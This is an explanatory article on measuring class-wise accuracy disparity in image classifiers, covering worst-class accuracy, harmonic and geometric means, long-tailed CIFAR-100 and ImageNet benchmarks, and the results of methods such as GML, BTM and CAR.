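# Class-wise accuracy disparity in image classification: how worst-class error is measured and why overall accuracy hides it

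## How per-class accuracy is measured and why the average hides bad classes

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or stages of a disease. Researchers train it on a set of labeled pictures, called the training set, and then test it on other pictures, called the test set. They usually summarize the result as overall accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly. Class-wise accuracy disparity is the variation in accuracy between classes. A model can label nearly all pictures of one class correctly and nearly all pictures of another wrongly, and its overall accuracy may not reveal the difference.

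In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. They pooled three public collections into 39,970 images and kept 7,948 for the test, with no patient in both the training and test data. The model graded 79.4% of the test images correctly, but it detected essentially none of the 587 mild cases and recognised only 128 of the 455 cases in the most severe grade.

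| True grade | Test images | Graded "healthy" | Graded correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5,584 | 5,447 | 5,447 | 98% |
| Mild | 587 | 497 | almost none | 0% |
| Moderate | 1,322 | 548 | about 735 | 56% |
| Severe | 455 | 107 | 128 | 28% |

Healthy eyes make up 70.3% of the test photographs, so a program that always answered "healthy" would be 70.3% accurate. The trained network scores only nine percentage points higher. Toure and Stephens, who study how to measure a model's uncertainty about each class, report these figures and warn that accuracy can mislead on such data.

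### Recall, precision and the confusion matrix

Counts like these come from a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each class the model can predict and a column for each true class (some papers swap the two). The model scores every class, and under top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, only the highest-scoring class counts as its prediction. Each test image adds one to the cell for its predicted and true classes, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal.

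*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) defines two ratios for each class in this grid. Recall is the diagonal cell divided by its column total, which counts all test images that truly belong to the class. Precision is the same cell divided by its row total, which counts all images to which the model gave that label. Per-class accuracy is another name for recall. For the severe grade of retinopathy, recall is 28% and precision is 75%, so the network seldom grades an eye as severe but is right three times out of four when it does. For healthy eyes, recall is higher than precision. Recall is 98%, but about 1,150 of the roughly 6,600 eyes that the network graded healthy had the disease.

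Per-class accuracy is built on recall rather than precision because recall does not depend on how common each class is in the test set. In an example from Opitz, a model classifies 25 images of class x and 15 of class y, and gets 15 of the x images and 10 of the y images right. Recall is then 60% for x and 67% for y. If the number of y images doubles and the model makes mistakes on them at the same rate, both recalls stay the same. However, precision falls from 75% to 60% for x and rises from 50% to 67% for y, even though the model has not changed.

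A drawback of per-class recall is that it does not measure false alarms. Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 healthy eyes and 50 severely diseased ones, and a model finds all 50 but also grades 100 of the healthy eyes as severe. Recall is 99% for the healthy class and 100% for the severe one, but two of every three "severe" verdicts are wrong. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) includes this problem among its examples. Equal class sizes do not remove it when there are many classes. With 100 classes of 100 test images each, and 99% recall in every class, the errors from the other 99 classes could all land on a single label, and half the images given that label would be false alarms.

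### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Write $a_i$ for the accuracy of class $i$, $n_i$ for its number of test images and $N$ for the size of the whole test set. The correct answers in class $i$ number $n_i a_i$, so

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i a_i = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, a_i .$$

Overall accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies, weighted by each class's share of the test images. In the retinopathy test, healthy eyes contribute 68.5 of the 79.4 percentage points of overall accuracy, and severe cases contribute 1.6. If the network had recognised every severe case, overall accuracy would have risen by about four points, which a reader might well attribute to a better training recipe.

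An obvious fix is to give every class the same weight by taking the plain mean of the per-class accuracies. Opitz calls this mean macro recall, and *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (De Alvis and Seneviratne, 2024) lists it as balanced accuracy. It is the probability that the model correctly classifies a random image from a randomly chosen class. For the retinopathy model it is 45%, compared with 79.4% without equal weighting. Blind guessing among the four grades would give 25%.

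Taking the plain mean of the per-class accuracies can still hide a failing class. Du and Wu (2023) point out in *No One Left Behind* that on a balanced test set, which has equally many images in every class, this mean equals overall accuracy. The standard research benchmarks are balanced, so weighting the classes equally doesn't change the score on them.

Most of the evidence on class gaps comes from two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-100 as a set of 32×32-pixel colour images in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. The classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The trees superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The related CIFAR-10 has ten classes, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. The version of ImageNet that researchers have used since 2012 has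 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports about 1.28 million training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and a validation set with exactly 50 images per class. Most papers report their results on the validation set.

If a model's accuracy on one ImageNet class falls from 100% to 0%, it misclassifies 50 more images out of 50,000, and overall accuracy drops by 0.1 point. One more correct image in each of 50 other classes would make up the loss. On CIFAR-100, the same collapse affects 100 images out of 10,000 and lowers overall accuracy by one point. Published methods often differ by about that much, so a reader who saw only overall accuracy could not tell a lost class from an ordinary difference between methods. In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) look at the weakest classes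 separately because even a class with zero accuracy has little effect on overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy can mislead even when there are few classes and none of them collapses. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) compares seven variants of a network that learns layer by layer, and reports the accuracy of each on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy ranges only from 90.95% to 91.36%, while accuracy on cats, the hardest class for every variant, ranges from 74.5% to 80.2%. The variant with the highest accuracy on cats has the lowest overall accuracy. The variant with the lowest accuracy on cats scores 0.2 points higher overall but misclassifies 57 more of the 1,000 test cats.

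### Measures of the weakest classes

The most direct way to show bad classes that the average hides is to report worst-class accuracy, the lowest of the per-class accuracies, $\min_i a_i$. Worst-class error is one minus this value. Both depend on a single class, and when a class has only 50 test images, each image changes its accuracy by two percentage points, so which class ranks last depends a good deal on chance.

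Worst-k accuracy takes in more of the bad tail. Rank the classes by accuracy and average the lowest $k$. Shao and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Worst@}k = \frac{1}{k}\,\min_{|K|=k}\ \sum_{i\in K} a_i ,$$

where $K$ runs over all sets of $k$ classes; the minimum simply picks out the worst ones. Nothing fixes the right $k$. On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues report values from 5 to 100 side by side. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) uses a share of the classes instead and prints the average, the worst 20% of classes and the worst class together. That seems the better habit, since a fixed $k$ of ten covers a tenth of CIFAR-100 and a hundredth of ImageNet.

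Spread is another thing one can measure. The best-to-worst gap is the highest per-class accuracy minus the lowest. The standard deviation across classes uses all of them:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

with $n$ the number of classes and $\bar a$ their plain mean. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, show the ingredients of this sum class by class, as bars above and below the average. Spread on its own is a poor guide to quality. A model that scores 30% on every class has a standard deviation of zero.

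The geometric and harmonic means combine level and evenness in one figure:

$$\text{GM} = \sqrt[n]{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}, \qquad \text{HM} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{a_1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{a_n}} .$$

The geometric and harmonic means of the per-class accuracies equal the plain mean when all classes have the same accuracy and fall below it otherwise. Opitz interprets the product under the root in the geometric mean as roughly the chance that the model correctly classifies one random image from every class. The root adjusts for the number of classes. The harmonic mean has the sum of the reciprocal accuracies in its denominator. An accuracy of 50% adds 2 to that sum and an accuracy of 1% adds 100, so one very weak class can outweigh dozens of good ones.

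Two hypothetical models illustrate how the measures behave on ten classes of equal size. Model A scores 80% on every class, while model B scores 88% on nine classes and 8% on the tenth.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (plain mean) | 80% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 80% | 69% |
| Harmonic mean | 80% | 44% |
| Worst three classes | 80% | 61% |
| Worst class | 80% | 8% |
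| Worst-class error | 20% | 92% |
| Best-to-worst gap | 0 points | 80 points |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 24 points |

Model B has 88% accuracy on nine classes and 8% on the tenth, so its plain mean is (9 × 88 + 8) / 10 = 80%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of 0.88⁹ × 0.08, or 69%. In the harmonic mean, the nine good classes together add 10.2 to the denominator and the bad class alone adds 12.5, so the result is 10 / 22.7, or 44%. The three lowest accuracies are 8%, 88% and 88%, which average 61%. Nine classes differ from the plain mean by 8 points and one differs by 72, so the standard deviation is 24 points.

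Each measure misses some differences between models. If model B had 8% accuracy on three classes instead of one, its minimum and gap would stay the same, but its worst-three average would fall from 61% to 8%. The standard deviation does not distinguish an unusually bad class from an unusually good one. A model with 12% accuracy on nine classes and 92% on the tenth has the same standard deviation as B, 24 points, and the same gap, 80 points. On its own, B's worst-three average of 61% suggests three mediocre classes, when B has one very bad class.

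### One family of averages

The plain mean, the geometric and harmonic means and the minimum are all cases of one formula. Yu, Du and Wu (2024), in *Reviving Undersampling for Long-Tailed Learning*, write it as the generalized mean with exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} .$$

With $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the plain mean, and with $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but its value approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches zero. As $p$ goes towards minus infinity, the lowest accuracy increasingly dominates the sum, and $M_p$ approaches the minimum. Model B already scores about 10% at $p = -10$.

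What the exponent really sets is an exchange rate between classes. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial a_i} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{M_p}{a_i}\right)^{1-p},$$

so a point gained on a weak class is worth $(a_{\text{strong}}/a_{\text{weak}})^{1-p}$ times as much as a point gained on a strong one. In model B the ratio of the accuracies is 88 to 8, or 11. Under the plain mean a point on the bad class counts the same as a point anywhere else. Under the geometric mean it counts 11 times as much, and under the harmonic mean 121 times. Under the minimum, only the bad class counts.

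Yu and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean to the geometric mean because it is closer to the lowest class accuracy. For two classes at 10% and 90%, the plain mean is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%. The choice of mean can reverse the ranking of real models. Du and Wu tested several training methods on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal numbers of training images per class and a balanced test set. RIDE beats BSCE on overall accuracy (48.64% to 42.24%) and the geometric mean (38.71% to 35.16%), but loses on the harmonic mean (23.86% to 26.24%). The worst-class accuracy is 2% for RIDE and 3% for BSCE.

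De Alvis and Seneviratne write that raising the harmonic mean goes directly with raising the least accurate classes. This holds when some classes are close to zero, but much less so when the bad classes are merely mediocre. The extra weight that the harmonic mean gives a bad class depends on the ratio between accuracies, and 96% to 75% is a ratio of only 1.3. For example, the CIFAR-10 variant with 74.5% accuracy on cats has a harmonic mean of 90.62%, and the one with 80.2% on cats has 90.66%. Researchers adopted the harmonic mean to reveal such differences, but here it almost hides a gap of nearly six points on the worst class, as the ordinary average does. The two variants are easier to tell apart by worst-class accuracy or by standard deviation (6.5 points for the first, 4.9 for the second).

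If even one class has zero accuracy, the geometric mean is zero, and so is the limit of the harmonic mean, regardless of the other accuracies. A model that has zero accuracy on one class out of a thousand therefore gets the same score as a model that has zero accuracy on two hundred. Du and Wu report a geometric mean of 21.03% and a harmonic mean of 2.05%, with asterisks, for a baseline whose lowest per-class accuracy was 0%. These values are possible only if some small number replaced the zeros. A smaller replacement gives a lower mean, so harmonic means from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same replacement.

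Theory narrows the choice of exponent but does not settle it. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) applies economists' axioms for combining the well-being of many people to machine learning, and concludes that generalized means are effectively the only reasonable family. Where more is better, as with accuracy, its fairness axiom restricts the exponent to 1 or below. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) calls $p = 1$ utilitarian, $p = 0$ Nash social welfare, and the limit at minus infinity, where only the worst-off matter, egalitarian. These axioms concern people's well-being, and a class of images has none, so the case for a low exponent has to rest on the consequences of errors on the weak classes.

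Researchers rarely justify their choice of metric. Opitz reviewed 42 papers reporting the results of classification contests in language processing, and found that 73.8% gave either no reason for their metric or a stock phrase such as "As is standard". In one of these contests, which sorted tweets into three sentiment classes, a joint winner had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-placed system had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and would have beaten that winner on overall accuracy and on the geometric and harmonic means of the recalls. The organisers ranked systems by the plain mean of the recalls, which Opitz considers sound, but a different sound measure would have produced a different winner.

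Opitz advises reporting the recall of every class when there are few classes, and the variance across classes when there are many. Papers on image classification with hundreds of classes more often report averages over groups of classes. Some group the classes by number of training images, and others, such as *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), group them by difficulty. A group average can hide a failing class for the same reason the overall average can.

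### Which failures matter

Per-class measures matter because errors on some classes do more harm than errors on others. Benz and colleagues give the standard example of a self-driving car, where the class with low accuracy may be "human". A good average over all road objects does not make up for this, and may do harm by encouraging people to trust the system.

Worst-class accuracy treats all classes alike, but the class with the lowest accuracy may not be the one where errors do the most harm. In the retinopathy test, the worst class is the mild grade, at 0%. Toure and Stephens count mild cases as safe, together with healthy eyes, because only the moderate and severe grades require treatment. A developer who worked on worst-class accuracy alone would start with the mild grade and could leave severe cases at 28%. Errors within a class can also differ in harm. The network graded 220 severe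 cases as moderate, and those patients would still be treated, but it graded another 107 as healthy. Toure and Stephens therefore track the share of cases needing treatment that the model places in a safe grade. That share is about 37% on the full test set (655 of 1,777), based on the counts in the table. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, likewise advises against balanced accuracy where some classes matter more than others or some confusions are worse than others. The same advice applies to the harmonic mean and the minimum, which are also computed only from recalls.

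A class is also different from a demographic group, although papers use the word "fairness" for both. The class is what the model predicts, while the group is an attribute of the person the image or record is about. Tests of group fairness compare the same classes across different people. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) computes one confusion matrix for each protected group and, under equality of opportunity, requires the rates of correct detection on the diagonal to match across groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a bank that sorts applicants from three demographic groups into three credit tiers. Demographic parity requires each tier to receive the same share of every group, but it lets the tiers differ in size by any amount.

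A gap between classes can exist without a gap between groups, and vice versa. If the retinopathy network found 28% of severe cases among both women and men, and its rates for the two groups matched as closely on the other grades, it would satisfy equality of opportunity and still miss most severe disease. A second network might find 80% of every grade overall, and so have no class gap, but find 90% among men and 70% among women. Checking for both gaps requires a table of accuracy by class and group, and its cells quickly run short of test images. In a few cases the two gaps coincide. One of the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 is "people", and its five classes are baby, boy, girl, man and woman, so a gap between those classes is also a gap between kinds of people.

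## Long-tailed CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: classes grouped by number of training images

Most real-world image datasets have many images for a few classes and few for the rest. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet don't, so researchers who study uneven data usually create it by deleting training images from a balanced dataset. They leave the test set balanced, but overall accuracy can still hide a failing class.

### How researchers cut the datasets

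In CIFAR100-LT, the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, class sizes shrink by a fixed percentage from one class to the next. Write $N_k$ for the number of training images in class $k$, $C$ for the number of classes and $\rho$ for the imbalance ratio. Then

$$N_k = N_1\,\mu^{k-1}, \qquad \mu = \rho^{-1/(C-1)} .$$

With 500 images in the first class, 100 classes and a ratio of 100, $\mu$ is about 0.955. Each class keeps roughly 4.5% fewer images than the one before it, down to five in the last. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, counts 10,847 training images remaining from the original 50,000. By the formula, the 35 largest classes hold about four-fifths of the remaining images and the 30 smallest about 3%. The size of a class depends only on its place in the class order, so an easy class can have five images and a hard one 500. *Long-Tailed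 Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) credits the exponential method to Cui and colleagues (2019).

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-LT and Places-LT in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. Places-LT comes from Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They drew the class sizes from a Pareto distribution, a power law that makes a few classes very large and most small. ImageNet-LT keeps about 9% of ImageNet's training images.

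| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | about 437,500 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 3 |

*To Balance or Not to Balance* (2019) also lists a validation set for ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, with 20 images per class on average, so researchers can choose settings without using the test images. iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs, is naturally long-tailed. It has three test images per species, which is too few for a meaningful worst-class figure, so Du and Wu leave the dataset out.

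### Many, Medium and Few

Liu and colleagues also set the convention for reporting results on these datasets. They wanted one system to handle common, rare and unseen classes, and overall accuracy did not show where a method gained or lost accuracy. So they also reported the average accuracy of three groups of classes: Many (over 100 training images), Medium (20 to 100) and Few (under 20).

Results on ImageNet-LT show why it is useful to report accuracy by group. A plain network scored 40.9% on the Many group, 10.7% on Medium and 0.4% on Few. One correct test image adds 2 percentage points to a class's accuracy, so an average of 0.4% means that at least four out of five Few classes scored zero. Lifted Loss, a method that pushes images of different classes apart, raised the Few group to 17.9% but lowered the Many group to 35.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.8%, which hides the loss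 on common classes.

Yuan's experiments on CIFAR100-LT also support grouping the classes. Uniform sampling gives every training image the same chance of being drawn. Class-balanced sampling picks a class first and then an image from it, so a class with five images is drawn as often as one with 500. Progressive sampling starts uniform and ends class-balanced. Yuan trained the same network three times with each scheme.

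| Group | Uniform | Progressive | Class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 66.7% | 64.9% | 57.7% |
| Medium | 38.4% | 38.6% | 32.1% |
| Few | 10.8% | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| All classes | 39.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |

Progressive and uniform sampling are indistinguishable on overall accuracy, and in one of the three runs uniform sampling came out ahead. On the Few group, progressive sampling won every time, by 2.1 to 3.2 points. Class-balanced sampling did worse than uniform sampling even on the rare classes it is meant to help. Yuan's explanation is that the network memorises the handful of images it sees again and again. (Yuan reports the best test accuracy from 200 passes through the data, so all the levels are probably a little flattering.)

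Papers differ slightly on the boundaries between groups. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) puts a class with exactly 20 images in the Few group, while *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* (2026) puts it in Medium. By the formula above, CIFAR100-LT has one such class, so its Few group has 31 classes under the first definition and 30 under the second.

### Failing classes inside a group

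Du and Wu argue that the three groups are too coarse. If five of the 30 Few classes in CIFAR100-LT have 0% accuracy and the other 25 have 36%, the group average is 30%, the same as if all 30 classes had 30% accuracy. A researcher who tracks only the Few average can raise it by improving the 25 better classes while the other five stay at zero.

They also dispute the assumption that the rare classes are the weak ones. When they plotted the accuracy of all 100 classes after training on CIFAR100-LT, some Few classes had higher accuracy than classes in the Many and Medium groups. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites the same observation from Sinha and colleagues (2022) and Ma and colleagues (2023). The number of training images matters on average, as the gap between 66.7% and 10.8% in Yuan's table shows, but it doesn't identify the classes that fail. A method that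 targets the Few group doesn't address a weak class in the Many group, and that class's low accuracy barely lowers the Many average.

Du and Wu computed the worst-class accuracy and the harmonic mean for existing methods on CIFAR100-LT. The baseline uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, and the other methods each add some remedy for class imbalance.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Worst class |
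|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.7% | 21.0%* | 2.1%* | 0% |
| BSCE | 42.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 3% |
| LDAM | 43.5% | 33.6% | 21.5% | 3% |
| LADE | 44.4% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 5% |
| DiVE | 45.1% | 37.1% | 25.2% | 2% |
| MiSLAS | 47.1% | 40.2% | 30.9% | 5% |
| RIDE | 48.6% | 38.7% | 23.9% | 2% |
| PaCo | 51.2% | 45.3% | 36.4% | 5% |

*With a small number in place of zero accuracies.

Mean accuracy rises by nine points from BSCE to PaCo, while worst-class accuracy stays between 2% and 5%. The contrast is sharper on ImageNet-LT, where mean accuracy rises from 43.9% with cross-entropy to 58.5% with PaCo, but all six methods that Du and Wu list have at least one class with 0% accuracy.

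LADE also overtakes RIDE on the harmonic mean, as BSCE does. It is more than four points behind RIDE on the plain mean, nearly level on the geometric mean and almost nine points ahead on the harmonic mean. Du and Wu caution that the methods used very different training settings, so their results are not strictly comparable. The differences in the last column are also tiny, since each percentage point is a single test image. But nothing in that column suggests that the gains in mean accuracy reached the worst class.

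### A loss built from the geometric mean

Du and Wu wanted to train for a high harmonic mean. Its reciprocals make training numerically unstable when an accuracy is near zero, so they used the geometric mean as a stand-in. With $a_c$ for the accuracy of class $c$, the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[C]{a_1 a_2\cdots a_C} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log a_c\right),$$

so raising it is the same as lowering $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log a_c$. A network cannot train on that expression directly. It learns by following small changes in a smooth quantity, and $a_c$ is a count of right and wrong answers, which changes in jumps. Du and Wu therefore replace $a_c$ with $\bar p_c$, the average probability that the network gives to the correct label over the images of class $c$ in the current training batch. If that batch holds $m_c$ such images, and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct label for image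 $i$, the geometric mean loss (GML) is

$$L_{\text{GML}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log \bar p_c, \qquad \bar p_c = \frac{1}{m_c}\sum_{i\in c} p_i .$$

Cross-entropy takes the logarithm for each image and then averages over images, so classes with more images have more weight in the loss. GML averages the probabilities within each class before taking the logarithm, so each class contributes one equally weighted term. The slope of the loss with respect to $\bar p_c$ is $-1/(C\bar p_c)$, which is ten times as steep for a class with an average probability of 5% as for a class at 50%.

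One more correction goes into the probabilities. If $o_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$, Du and Wu compute them during training as

$$p_j = \frac{N_j\,e^{o_j}}{\sum_c N_c\,e^{o_c}},$$

a form they take from BSCE. The factor $N_j$ favours large classes, so the network has to learn higher raw scores for small classes to make up for it. At test time the factor disappears and the higher scores remain.

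Much of GML's gain comes from this class-size correction. Du and Wu apply GML to a network that another method has already trained. They freeze its representation, reset the classifier head and retrain only the head. Starting from the cross-entropy baseline, this gives a harmonic mean of 31.3% and a worst-class accuracy of 6%. Without the correction, the harmonic mean is 5.1% and the worst class is back at zero. Retraining the head with ordinary cross-entropy plus a class-size correction gives 27.6% and 4%, so the geometric mean itself adds only about four points to the harmonic mean.

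Retraining the head of a PaCo model raises worst-class accuracy from 5% to 9% and lowers mean accuracy from 51.2% to 50.5%. Du and Wu then average the probabilities from the old and new heads, because the old head is still better on the classes that were strong before. Averaging raises worst-class accuracy to 15%, ten points above the original PaCo model, and lowers mean accuracy to 49.8%, 1.4 points below it. The harmonic mean is 41.0%, up from 36.4% for the original model.

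That gain depends on two settings. Before averaging, Du and Wu divide each head's raw scores by a number called a temperature. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the head has less influence on the result.

| Temperature, old head | Temperature, new head | Harmonic mean | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41.0% | 15% |
| 1 | 2 | 38.9% | 8% |
| 1 | 3 | 36.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 40.2% | 15% |
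| 2 | 2 | 41.0% | 15% |
| 2 | 3 | 40.4% | 11% |
| 3 | 1 | 39.6% | 15% |

Worst-class accuracy ranges from 5% to 15% depending on the pair of temperatures, without any retraining. With temperatures of 1 and 3, worst-class accuracy is the same as PaCo's and the harmonic mean is slightly lower. Du and Wu describe the settings as easy to tune, and most pairs do work well, but a user who weakened the new head too much would lose the improvement in worst-class accuracy.

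Results on the larger datasets are more modest. On ImageNet-LT, GML lowers PaCo's mean accuracy from 58.5% to 55.6%, or to 57.2% with both heads, and raises its worst-class accuracy from zero to 2%, which is one correct image out of 50. On Places-LT, GML raises MiSLAS's worst-class accuracy from 3% to 5% with almost no loss in the mean, but the cross-entropy baseline still has a class with zero accuracy after GML.

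### The harmonic mean when a class is at zero

A single class with zero accuracy would make the harmonic mean zero, so Du and Wu replace each zero with 0.001 (0.1%). The result depends heavily on the value chosen.

If a model scores 50% on 99 classes and 0% on one, the 99 classes add 198 to the sum of reciprocals. With a floor of 0.001, the last class adds 1,000, and the harmonic mean is 100 / 1,198, or 8%. With a floor of 0.01, it adds only 100, and the same model's harmonic mean is 100 / 298, or 34%. On CIFAR-100, one correct test image also gives a class an accuracy of 0.01, so under the usual floor of 0.001 a single lucky guess can raise the harmonic mean from 8% to 34%. The geometric mean rises only from 47% to 48%.

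The effect is large in the published results too. PaCo's harmonic mean on ImageNet-LT is 21.8%, so the reciprocals of its 1,000 class accuracies add up to about 4,590. Each class at the floor contributes 1,000, and the rest contribute at least 1,700, which is what they would add if they all had the same accuracy. PaCo must have one or two classes at zero, since three would push the sum above 4,590. If it has two, one more correct image in each would raise the harmonic mean to 37%, with the other 49,998 test images unchanged. GML's harmonic mean is 43.7%, and much of its gain over PaCo may come from a couple of images.

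*Selective Mixup Fine-Tuning for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Ramasubramanian, Rangwani and colleagues, 2024) reports a harmonic mean of 0.0 for a network with zero accuracy on some classes. Du and Wu's floor would have given the same network a positive score. Even when two papers use the same floor, their scores are hard to interpret unless both papers also report how many classes are at the floor.

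### Training for the harmonic mean

Yu and colleagues, including Du and Wu, tried to raise the harmonic mean by undersampling, which means discarding images from common classes until all classes are the same size. Researchers had mostly avoided undersampling on long-tailed data because it leaves so few images. With five images per class, Places-LT shrinks from 62,500 training images to 1,825.

In Balanced Training and Merging (BTM), Yu and colleagues balance the classes only after training a network on all the data. They draw ten small balanced samples, each with ten images per class, fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each sample, and average the weights of the ten copies into one network. Finally, they retrain the classifier head in the usual way.

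In their first experiment, on Places-LT, a network from the first stage of MiSLAS went from a harmonic mean of 1.5% to 26.4% after fine-tuning on one five-image sample. But MiSLAS's second stage, which retrains the classifier head, reaches 28.8% on its own. Adding BTM between the two stages raises this to 29.8% and the worst class's accuracy from 3% to 4%, while mean accuracy stays at about 40%. The gain is small but real, since no class is at zero before or after.

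In the headline result, BTM is applied to GPaCo, a successor to PaCo, on Places-LT. It raises the harmonic mean from 10.9% to 29.4% and the geometric mean by less than a point, and lowers mean accuracy by one point. GPaCo's worst class had zero accuracy, and the arithmetic used above for PaCo again gives one or two such classes. If there were two, raising both to 2% would alone bring the harmonic mean to 25%.

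The floor also distorts Yu and colleagues' test of how many balanced samples to use. The harmonic mean is 28.2% with eight samples and 15.2% with 20. They suggest overfitting as a possible reason, and mean accuracy does fall by 1.6 points. But the worst class also drops from 2% to zero, and that change alone would lower the harmonic mean to 16%.

The two methods can be compared on ImageNet-LT, where both start from PaCo:

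| Method | Mean accuracy | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCo | 58.5% | 51.3% | 21.8% | 0% |
| PaCo + GML | 55.6% | 50.7% | 43.7% | 2% |
| PaCo + BTM | 58.2% | 51.5% | 22.9% | 0% |

GML has almost twice the harmonic mean of BTM but is lower on the other two averages. Most of the gap in harmonic mean comes from the one or two classes where BTM has zero accuracy. Whether GML is the better method depends on how much one values classifying a single image correctly in a class that would otherwise have none correct.

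GML's gains may also be hard to reproduce. Du and Wu reported that adding GML to MiSLAS raised worst-class accuracy on Places-LT from 3% to 5%. When Yu and colleagues repeated the combination, worst-class accuracy stayed at 3% and the harmonic mean rose only from 28.75% to 28.81%.

SelMix, a method from Ramasubramanian and colleagues, blends the features of images from two classes during fine-tuning, favouring the pairs of classes whose blending should most improve a chosen measure on a validation set. Starting from a first-stage MiSLAS network on CIFAR100-LT, SelMix gives a harmonic mean of 38.2%, compared with 30.9% for the ordinary second stage, and raises mean accuracy from 47.0% to 48.3%. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, it raises worst-class accuracy from 72.5% to 79.2%.

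For CIFAR100-LT they also report a "minimum" that rises from 15.2% to 41.3%. This is the lower of two averages, one over the 90 largest classes and one over the ten smallest. It is not worst-class accuracy, because either average can include a class with 0% accuracy. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) likewise reports a minimum over head and tail classes on CIFAR100-LT and over individual classes on CIFAR-10.

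### Results from 2025 and 2026

Papers still normally report long-tailed results by frequency group. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) uses overall, Many, Medium and Few accuracy as its four metrics. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* uses the same four, and *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* reports them for ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, they aim to improve accuracy on the worst class, and they report it. Their method, CAR, keeps a running estimate of the confusion matrix during training, leaving out correct answers and scaling up errors on rare classes. It then penalises the matrix's spectral norm, a measure of its overall size that grows when errors are concentrated in one pattern. They trained a small vision transformer,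 a network that processes an image as a set of patches, with CAR and with earlier methods. ConCutMix, in the last row, creates extra training images by combining existing ones.

| Method | CIFAR100-LT, overall | CIFAR100-LT, worst class | ImageNet-LT, overall | ImageNet-LT, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced loss | 42.1% | 0% | 48.1% | 0% |
| GML | 50.2% | 8% | 55.2% | 8% |
| SAFA | 48.0% | 8% | 55.3% | 10% |
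| CAR | 51.9% | 14% | 57.5% | 18% |
| CAR + ConCutMix | 55.7% | 18% | 60.1% | 22% |

Here overall accuracy and worst-class accuracy improve together, though CAR on its own lowers accuracy on the common classes by a few points. The network still misclassifies about four in five images from the worst class. With CAR, even the lowest class accuracy on the training set is above 90%, so the network does learn its training images, but what it learns from a few images doesn't generalize to new ones.

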